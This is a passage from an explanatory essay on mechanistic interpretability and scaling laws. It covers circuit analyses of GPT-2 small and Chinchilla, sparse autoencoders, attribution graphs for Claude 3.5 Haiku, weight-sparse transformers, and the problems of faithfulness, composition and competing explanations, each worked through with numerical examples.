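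Lange's objections are good, but they concern *why* a minimal model explains, and someone can accept them while agreeing that an explanation may omit details that make no difference. For neural networks, it matters more whether anyone has shown that the omitted details make no difference. Kaplan and colleagues observed that width and depth have little effect on the loss, but this observation doesn't explain why. The quantisation model does better because its sum depends only on how often the network needs each quantum. Replacing a fact about France with an equally useful rule of grammar therefore leaves the curve unchanged. Michaud and colleagues also derive exact or approximate power laws when the benefit of learning varies between quanta. But all of this assumes that language models have quanta, and whether they do is another case of Sullivan's link uncertainty.

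The second premise is therefore false as a general claim. We can explain why the best learning rate changes with width without knowing what a network has learned. We may soon be able to explain the exponents of scaling laws in the same way. The premise remains plausible for phenomena that depend on the particular algorithm a network has learned, such as the failure of Pizza networks on numbers that lie opposite each other.

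### Do different networks end up alike?

A theory that omits details is more promising if networks with different details behave alike. Simon and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence that they do. On vision tasks, transformers and convolutional networks, an older design, do about equally well when researchers match their data, computation and training methods. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Different datasets also share features, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages.

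Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in 2024 with the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the idea that the internal representations of different models converge as the models become more capable. They tested whether pictures that produced similar activations in a vision model also had captions that produced similar activations in a language model. By several measures, the agreement was greater for more capable language models.

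*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this increase comes from how researchers measure similarity. With a limited number of examples, some measures give higher scores to wider networks even if their activations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

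To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. If τ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. A score of 0.5 is worth 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's capability and a common measure that compares similarities between all the examples at once fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for another measure, which counts how many of an example's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which examples are neighbours but not in the distances between them. They also say the trend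 in measures of the first kind "disappears", which seems too strong for a correlation of 0.45.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up two differences. The measure that survived is local *and* ignores distances, while the ones that didn't are global *and* depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the examples into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many links two models share. After the same correction, agreement on these links also generally increased with capability. When the lengths of the links had to match as well, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. If the paper is right, models converge on which things are related, both locally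 and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

This is encouraging for a general theory of what networks learn from data, but it is weaker evidence that they compute in the same way. The Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so comparing neighbours could show close agreement between them even though they add by different methods.

### Why this answer?

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, with mechanistic interpretability linking the other two. They don't think learning mechanics alone can answer questions about meaning, because functions that involve meaning are hard to describe mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels,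 which is why people train networks to do it.

An average loss contains hardly any information about a single answer. If a model starts getting a patient's dose wrong, its probability for the correct token might drop from 90% to 10%, which raises the loss on that token by 2.2. Averaged over ten million tokens, roughly the number on which Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia, the increase is about 0.0000002.

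Researchers could look for laws about narrower quantities, such as how often models of different sizes refuse a certain kind of request. Such laws might be very useful, but they would still describe only rates. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, can have almost the same loss and refusal rate and yet respond differently to the same request. A law based only on size, data and computation can't explain the difference, because those are the same for both models.

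## Explaining a large model part by part: methods and coverage

When two models of the same size respond differently to the same request, the reason is in their weights and activations. To find it, researchers choose a behaviour, search for the components of the trained model that produce it, and check whether altering those components changes the behaviour as expected.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

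The best-studied case is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how it completes sentences like "After Mary and John went to the beach, John handed a towel to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification*. They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

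A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the *logit difference*, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, because many other words could follow. Explaining the logit difference therefore explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it expects a name.

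Their main tool was *patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a sentence like the one above, and again on the same sentence with three unrelated names. No name occurs twice in the second version, so it lacks the clue that the task depends on. They then repeated the first run, but replaced one head's output with its output from the second. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 2, say, that head was carrying information the model uses for the task. To find connections between components as well, they used a refinement called path patching, which changes a head's output only where it feeds into particular places, such as the final scores or another head's queries.

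They started at the final scores and worked backwards, and found 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", they attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
| Previous token heads | At "went", they record that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", they use that record to find "went", and also signal a repetition |
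| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", they collect these signals and turn the name movers away from "John" (S stands for "subject") |
| Name mover heads | At the final "to", they attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | They lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | They take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues checked the roles of most classes of heads separately. For example, the three name movers direct 59% of their attention to the right name on average. When they simulated full attention to a name, these heads placed that name among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on partly the repeated name itself, but mainly the position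 where it first occurred.

### Is the circuit the whole story?

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads. They used *mean ablation*, which replaces each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. Setting the output to zero is cruder, because later components may rely on its usual value. Suppose one number in a head's output is always 5, meaning "a name comes next", and another is 1 or −1 depending on which name it is. Zero ablation deletes both pieces of information, while mean ablation keeps the 5 and replaces only the other number with 0.

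With the other heads ablated, the logit difference was 3.10 instead of 3.56, so the circuit was 87% faithful in the behavioural sense. But Wang and colleagues left all the neuron layers in place. The model couldn't do the task at all without the neuron layers after the first, and nobody had worked out what those layers contributed.

A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. If a model has two independent ways of finding the name, either alone would pass the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues found a similar redundancy. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. They suspect it comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

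They therefore added a test of *completeness*, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. They did when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the combination of heads that would cause the greatest disagreement, they found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the negative and backup heads, came even closer to the full model's logit difference (within 0.1) but failed the completeness test more easily, so anyone relying on faithfulness alone would have preferred the worse explanation.

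The circuit did suggest a way to make the model choose the wrong name. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary in the middle of the prompt raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

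Later work casts doubt on the figure of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, evaluated the same circuit with slightly different methods. One method, which fits the original hypothesis better, ablates connections between components instead of whole components. It gave a median score well over 100%, which means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

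Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

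They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model expect a name should use zero ablation, while those who take that expectation for granted should use mean ablation. They supported this with tiny transformers whose algorithm they knew because a program had compiled it into the weights. Whether one connection belonged to the correct circuit depended on the ablation, and automatic search methods found the correct circuit perfectly once they used the ablation that matched it.

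This is the same point as with the apple, where the explanation depended on which alternative label one had in mind. It is a good answer to the disagreement between ablation methods but doesn't address the variation between sentences. If a circuit overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others, its average can look excellent even though it describes neither group well.

Researchers still use the task as a test case. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the sentences right. That is much lower than 99.3%, presumably because the model had to give the right name a higher probability than every other word, not just the other name.

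### Answer letters in a model 600 times larger

At Google DeepMind, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Their paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions. It tried to explain only how the model gets from the right answer to the matching letter, not how it determines which answer is right. Matching an answer to its letter can be hard for language models. A version with seven billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% when it had to give the letter.

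A transformer's final scores are the sum of what each component adds, apart from a rescaling. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore calculate the direct effect of all 5,120 heads and 80 neuron layers at once. They found that 32 heads and 13 neuron layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter. When they copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

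They then studied a group of "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it. The queries and keys of these heads are long lists of numbers, but three dimensions were enough to reproduce their effect. In these three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The heads seemed to use a general feature such as "third item in the list".

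If that were the whole explanation, changing the labels should make no difference. Lieberum and colleagues changed the format of the questions in several ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capitals such as O, E, B, P instead of A, B, C, D | The three-dimensional description recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
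| 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of A, B, C, D | The model did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

So the heads use something like an item's place in the list, but also something specific to the usual letters. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe the heads but warned that its variable names were only roughly right. They doubted that it could show how the heads would treat a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D.

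Identifying the important components worked about as well in Chinchilla as in GPT-2 small, but working out what those components compute succeeded only for questions in the familiar format. The study also explains only the last stage of answering a question. Finding the correct answer happens earlier and accounts for most of a model's ability on such tests.

### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and neuron layers are coarse units, and the same head or layer may do unrelated jobs in different texts. Individual neurons are often no easier to interpret, because many respond to a mixture of concepts. One suspected cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), as long as usually only one feature is present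 at a time. If the second feature is present with a strength of 2, the activations are (−1, 1.74). The third feature at the same strength would also give the first neuron an activation of −1, so that neuron alone can't distinguish the two features.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to disentangle such mixtures. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

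f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared difference penalises errors in the reconstruction. The other term penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active for any one input. A learned feature is a direction (a column of W₂, which researchers usually keep at length 1) together with a rule for how strongly it is present. The formula has no term for meaning, so researchers look at the texts in which a feature is most active and propose a label, which may be wrong.

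In the example with two neurons, a perfect autoencoder would encode (−1, 1.74) as (0, 2, 0). The penalty prevents this even if all three directions are correct. With λ = 0.2, the sum (2 − f)² + 0.2f is smallest when f is 1.9, so the reconstruction is 5% too weak. A real autoencoder also misses features it has no room for.

To find out how much these errors matter, researchers can run the language model with x̂ in place of x. Some ways of reporting the result understate the errors' effect. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction, and would be 10 if the activations were all zero. Measured against zeroed activations, the autoencoder preserves 97.5% of the model's performance. But by the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a model with a 10% higher loss would be about 3.5 times smaller. The missing 2.5% could include much of what the larger model has learned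 and the smaller one hasn't.

By mid-2024, researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters. In their 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez and colleagues list several ways autoencoders fail. Some features never activate, others are near-copies of each other, and retraining from different random weights can produce different features, so it is unclear whether any one set is the right one.

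### Replacing a model's neurons

Finding features doesn't explain how they affect each other. *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025 by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a method for tracing these effects. It uses *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a neuron layer from its input, so their features can replace the neurons in the calculation. In this version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The attention heads are left unchanged.

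They trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The *replacement model*, which runs the 18-layer model with features instead of neurons, predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. The test is demanding because errors in one layer carry over into the next, but the replacement still differs from the model it is supposed to explain on half of these tokens.

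To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors directly. If the neurons produce 1.0 for a given prompt and the features produce 0.8, they add a fixed 0.2. They also hold each head's attention at what it was in the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model for that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is no evidence that the replacement works in the same way as the model.

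They draw the result as an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which the graph does not explain. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to the next feature has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to that feature's input. The contributions from all sources add up to the full input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less important nodes. They measure what is left with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from words and features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the scores were:

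| Nodes kept | 236 | 137 | 55 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read at a glance therefore omits a lot, and its labels can also be wrong. For example, one feature that the researchers grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several calculations running in parallel. Some features deal only with the last digits. Those for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which favours sums ending in 5. Other features respond to the approximate size of the numbers, roughly 30 and roughly 59, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

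Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activity of particular features in the model itself. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the calculation of the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as it would if the last digit came from 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiment confirms that the two calculations are largely separate, but also shows that the graph doesn't predict the exact result of every change.

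Part of this resembles the Clock algorithm, since finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10. Ameisen and colleagues think their findings are broadly consistent with other research that found a Clock in language models. But the small networks only had to learn remainders, while Claude combines remainders with rough estimates.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in a variety of contexts. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article about their work, describes a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows the model identifying Texas, then combining it with the idea of a capital to get Austin. In another test, on a prompt about the opposite of "small", the researchers replaced the activity for "antonym" with that for "synonym". The model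 then answered "little" instead of "large".

These results are impressive, but they come from prompts on which the method worked. According to a summary on the website Knowledge Atlas, only about 25% of prompts give satisfying insight. The graphs are also most reliable over short distances. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

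Another limitation of attribution graphs is that they take attention as given. The central step in the Mary and John circuit is that the S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend to "Mary". An attribution graph would show information moving from "Mary" to the end of the sentence without explaining why. Wang and colleagues explain this attention but not the neuron layers, much of whose work Ameisen and colleagues explain with attribution graphs. Later methods have made some progress on attention, though they don't usually produce simple circuits.

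Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have published replications and extensions of the approach on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

### Training networks that are easier to take apart

One can train a network to be less tangled from the start, instead of disentangling a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers that learned to write Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

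They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a typical probability of 86% for the right token) when the activations in the rest of the model were replaced by their averages. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

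The complete circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, with no unexplained neuron layers or corrections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single one. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages over all the tokens so far, counting each opening bracket as 1 and every other token as 0. Suppose the threshold for two closing brackets is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, which is above the threshold, but among 20 tokens they give only 0.1, so the model should fail on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the trick with Mary's name, because few people would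 have expected the mistake without knowing the mechanism.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights simplifies the circuits and improves prediction, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

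Gao and colleagues have also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, but suggest that a bridged model could cover a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception.

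*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers each had their own interpretation, far more than in a dense model used for comparison. Such fractions need careful reading because weights of zero count as interpretable too. If 999 of every 1,000 weights in a network are zero, one could claim to have explained 99.9% of the weights without interpreting any of the nonzero ones.

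### What share of a model have researchers explained?

Every figure for coverage depends on what is measured. The 26 heads in the circuit for names make up 18% of GPT-2 small's heads, but only 1.1% of the combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. The 87% is one average on one kind of sentence. None of the studies measured what share of a model's total behavior they had explained, and for Chinchilla or Claude it must be tiny.

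A rough calculation suggests that explaining a large model piece by piece could be anything from a large project to an impossible one. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. In the quantisation model of Michaud and colleagues, about 8,400 quanta would cover 90% of predictions if α is 0.24. At one quantum per day, that would take one person about 35 years, which is feasible for a team. If α is 0.083, it would take 600 billion days. Both estimates assume that every quantum is as simple as closing a quotation mark, and harder ones would take longer.

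Automation could speed this up, and Gao and colleagues expect to need it for complex behaviour. They also think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. As of 2026, Barez and colleagues still count incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems, and they propose a common framework for evaluating explanations. The percentages below measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

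| Method | Model | Behaviour explained | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit of attention heads (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, 117 million parameters | Preferring one of two names in 15 kinds of sentence | 87% of the average logit difference, with the neuron layers left in place |
| Direct effects and patching (Lieberum and colleagues) | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Turning a known answer into a letter | 80% of the positive direct effect; a third to a half of the loss with random letters |
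| Replacement model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 18-layer model | Predicting the next token in general text | Same token as the original in 50% of harder cases |
| Attribution graphs (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | Single outputs, one prompt at a time | Satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts, by a second-hand figure |
| Weight-sparse training (Gao and colleagues) | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 20 simple Python tasks, three of them interpreted by hand | Enough of each task to reach a loss of 0.15 |

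## When explanations of parts add up to an explanation of the whole

Explaining every circuit in a large model would produce a very long list of explanations. To understand the model, researchers would also have to know which circuits act on a given input, how those circuits pass information to one another, and which one determines the output when their effects conflict.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar complaint about much of the research on explainable AI. They call its strategy "divide and conquer" because researchers develop many separate methods and match each to a particular kind of user and question. One popular method, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to a classifier's behaviour around a single decision to show which input features mattered there. Other methods tell people what they would have had to change about an application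 to get a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that such methods are useful, but argue that no number of these outputs reveals how the system works as a whole or what it will do in a new situation.

The "exclusive or" network shows why. Turning on x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ is off, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when x₂ is on. An explanation of either case can be correct, but averaging the two suggests that x₁ makes no difference. This network has only four possible inputs, so someone could collect an explanation for each one, but nobody could do this for a chatbot.

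Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers study trained networks as biologists study organisms. This means breaking a capacity down into simpler functions (*decomposition*), assigning each function to a part of the system (*localisation*), and rebuilding the system from these parts (*recomposition*). Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and his colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons respond to curves. The team traced the connections of these neurons backwards through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Early neurons detect edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and its responses to test images were very similar to the original's.

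Rebuilding a circuit is a harder test than ablation, because the new network can't rely on anything that the explanation left out. But Olah's team rebuilt only curve detection, and InceptionV1 also has to use curves to recognize dogs and cars. The experiment shows that recomposition can work for one part of one network, not that explanations of many such parts would add up to an explanation of the whole.

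### Composition and the spread of errors

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a requirement they call *compositional faithfulness*. The explanation of each part must be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the part from it, at least roughly, so that people can derive what the whole does from its parts and their connections. For example, "It computes a mathematical function" is true of every part of a network but fails this requirement because nobody could rebuild a part from that description.

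In slightly simplified notation, let f be a part of the model, f the function it computes, E(f) the explanation of it, and R(E(f)) the function that someone would rebuild from the explanation. If d measures how much two functions differ and ε is the tolerance, then every part f has to satisfy

d(f, R(E(f))) ≤ ε

Explanations must also satisfy a consistency condition, E(f) = B(f), where B assigns an explanation to a function based only on what the function does. This prevents researchers from calling a component a "name mover" just because of where it is in the model.

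The result depends on which inputs d covers. In the exclusive-or network, h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and someone might explain this neuron as "1 if both inputs are on, otherwise 0". For inputs that are fully on or off, a neuron rebuilt from this explanation gives the same output as the real one. For inputs of 0.7 and 0.7, the real neuron gives 0.4 and the rebuilt one gives 0. Gauderis and colleagues let the person asking for the explanation decide which inputs matter, so an explanation can be good enough for some purposes but not others.

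They write that rebuilding the parts necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is true if ε is zero, but they give no limit on how wrong the whole can be when each part is slightly wrong. Suppose a model first computes f(x) = 2x and then g(z) = 50z, and the explanations describe these as 2x + 0.01 and 50z + 0.01, so each is wrong by only 0.01. For x = 1 the model gives 100, but the combined explanation gives 50 × 2.01 + 0.01 = 100.51, an error of 0.51.

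In general, if every part can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor L, then the error after n parts in a row is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01, the largest possible errors are:

| Parts in a row | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 11 trillion |

These are worst cases, and real errors partly cancel. But when a model has to select one of several options, a tiny error can change which one it selects. Suppose g gives 1 when z is above 2 and 0 otherwise. Then x = 0.997 leads to 0 in the model (z = 1.994) and to 1 in the explanation (z = 2.004), even if the description of g is perfect. A language model makes this kind of selection whenever it picks the most probable token.

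Researchers can respond by requiring more accuracy from the parts whose errors later parts magnify, and by testing the combined explanation as well as the separate ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested the combined explanation with their replacement model, whose outputs often differed from the original model's. The spread of errors is therefore a practical problem for current methods, but it doesn't prove that explanations of parts can never add up to an explanation of the whole. How serious the problem is depends on L, which researchers can measure.

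The parts the architecture provides may also not be the best parts to explain. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a method that has to match every layer separately can't capture a regularity that spans several layers. A method that only has to match the final output can look for more natural parts, but then it may be unclear where those parts are in the original model, which someone would need to know to repair a particular component.

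### Several explanations of the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", and ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network. Eighty-five circuits always gave the right answer. They then interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the activations.

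Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and searched the network for them. This approach relies on *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a correct high-level description of a complicated system. Researchers map groups of activations to the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms but found 159 mappings that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

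Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger and trained on far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether the problem is better or worse there. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

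They call two explanations incompatible if the explanations name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But some such explanations can be true together. For example, a network could contain both of the earlier programs for "exclusive or", program A (which counts the inputs that are on) and program B (which has a neuron for "only x₁" and another for "only x₂"). It averages their outputs and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.25. Without program B, the average is still 0.5 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the network still answers correctly, as it also does without program A. Each program therefore passes as a complete circuit, even though the network uses both.

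Running a circuit on its own can't reveal this, because it shows only that the circuit is sufficient. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. An explanation that mentions only program A would fail this standard, while one that mentions both programs would pass.

A more damaging kind of plurality arises when researchers may map activations to variables in any way they like. According to Gauderis and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that any algorithm can then count as a description of any network. To see how a mapping can do the work itself, suppose that an untrained neuron has these activations:

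| Inputs x₁, x₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

A researcher could declare that activations of 0.47 and 0.58 mean "exactly one input is on" and that the other two values mean the opposite. The neuron would then seem to represent "exclusive or", although the researcher's list of meanings, not the neuron, computes it. A mapping that depends only on whether the activation is above some threshold couldn't do this, because the two values for "yes" lie between the two for "no".

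A researcher who allows only simple mappings will miss any features that the network represents in a more complicated form. Gauderis and colleagues instead count the length of the mapping as part of the length of the explanation. A mapping can then be an arbitrary list of activations, but the explanation becomes very long. This seems the better solution because it penalises arbitrary mappings without assuming that all features are represented simply.

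#### Is there a natural set of features?

Explanations of different circuits would be easier to combine if they all used the same set of basic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders provide such a set. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique and complete, and its units can't be divided further.

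Researchers trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2 small, then moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller set was incomplete. Others made it worse because they repeated information already captured by the smaller set. The larger sets contained features that could be broken down further. A second autoencoder, trained on the feature directions of the first, split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

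The penalty on feature activity helps to explain this. Suppose "blue" and "square" are two directions at right angles, and a blue square contains each with a strength of 1. If the penalty is 0.2 per unit of strength, using both features gives a total penalty of 0.4. A single "blue square" feature that points midway between them can represent the same thing with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which gives a penalty of 0.28. If the autoencoder has room for all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, it may therefore learn those instead of the six simpler features.

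Leask and colleagues conclude that training ever larger autoencoders probably won't produce canonical units, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They are unsure whether such units exist. Their experiments are good evidence against this method of finding them, but a method without the same penalty might do better.

#### Does it matter?

The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics treat different quantities as basic but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example to suggest that interpretability might also have to accept several theories. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

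Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network has only one ideal explanation, which describes its computation in terms of the structures it has learned. But their argument that a false explanation could succeed only by a miracle supports at most the claim that a successful explanation is roughly true. Two successful explanations could both be roughly true, such as one that uses "blue" and "square" separately and one that uses "blue square".

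Having several explanations is harmless if people can translate between them. Someone who describes one circuit in terms of colours and shapes can still connect it to a circuit that a colleague has described in terms of blue squares, though it takes extra work. It's a problem if two explanations have passed every test so far but predict different results for an experiment that nobody has done. At least one of them is then wrong about the network, and the remedy is to do the experiment.

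### Components that stand in for each other

GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this, but in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar compensation between layers in language models trained without dropout.

Adding up the effects of single parts is misleading when the parts compensate for each other. For example, component P might add 3 to the score of the right answer, while component Q adds 3 only when P is inactive.

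| Removed | Score from P | Score from Q | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | – |
| P | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | −3 |

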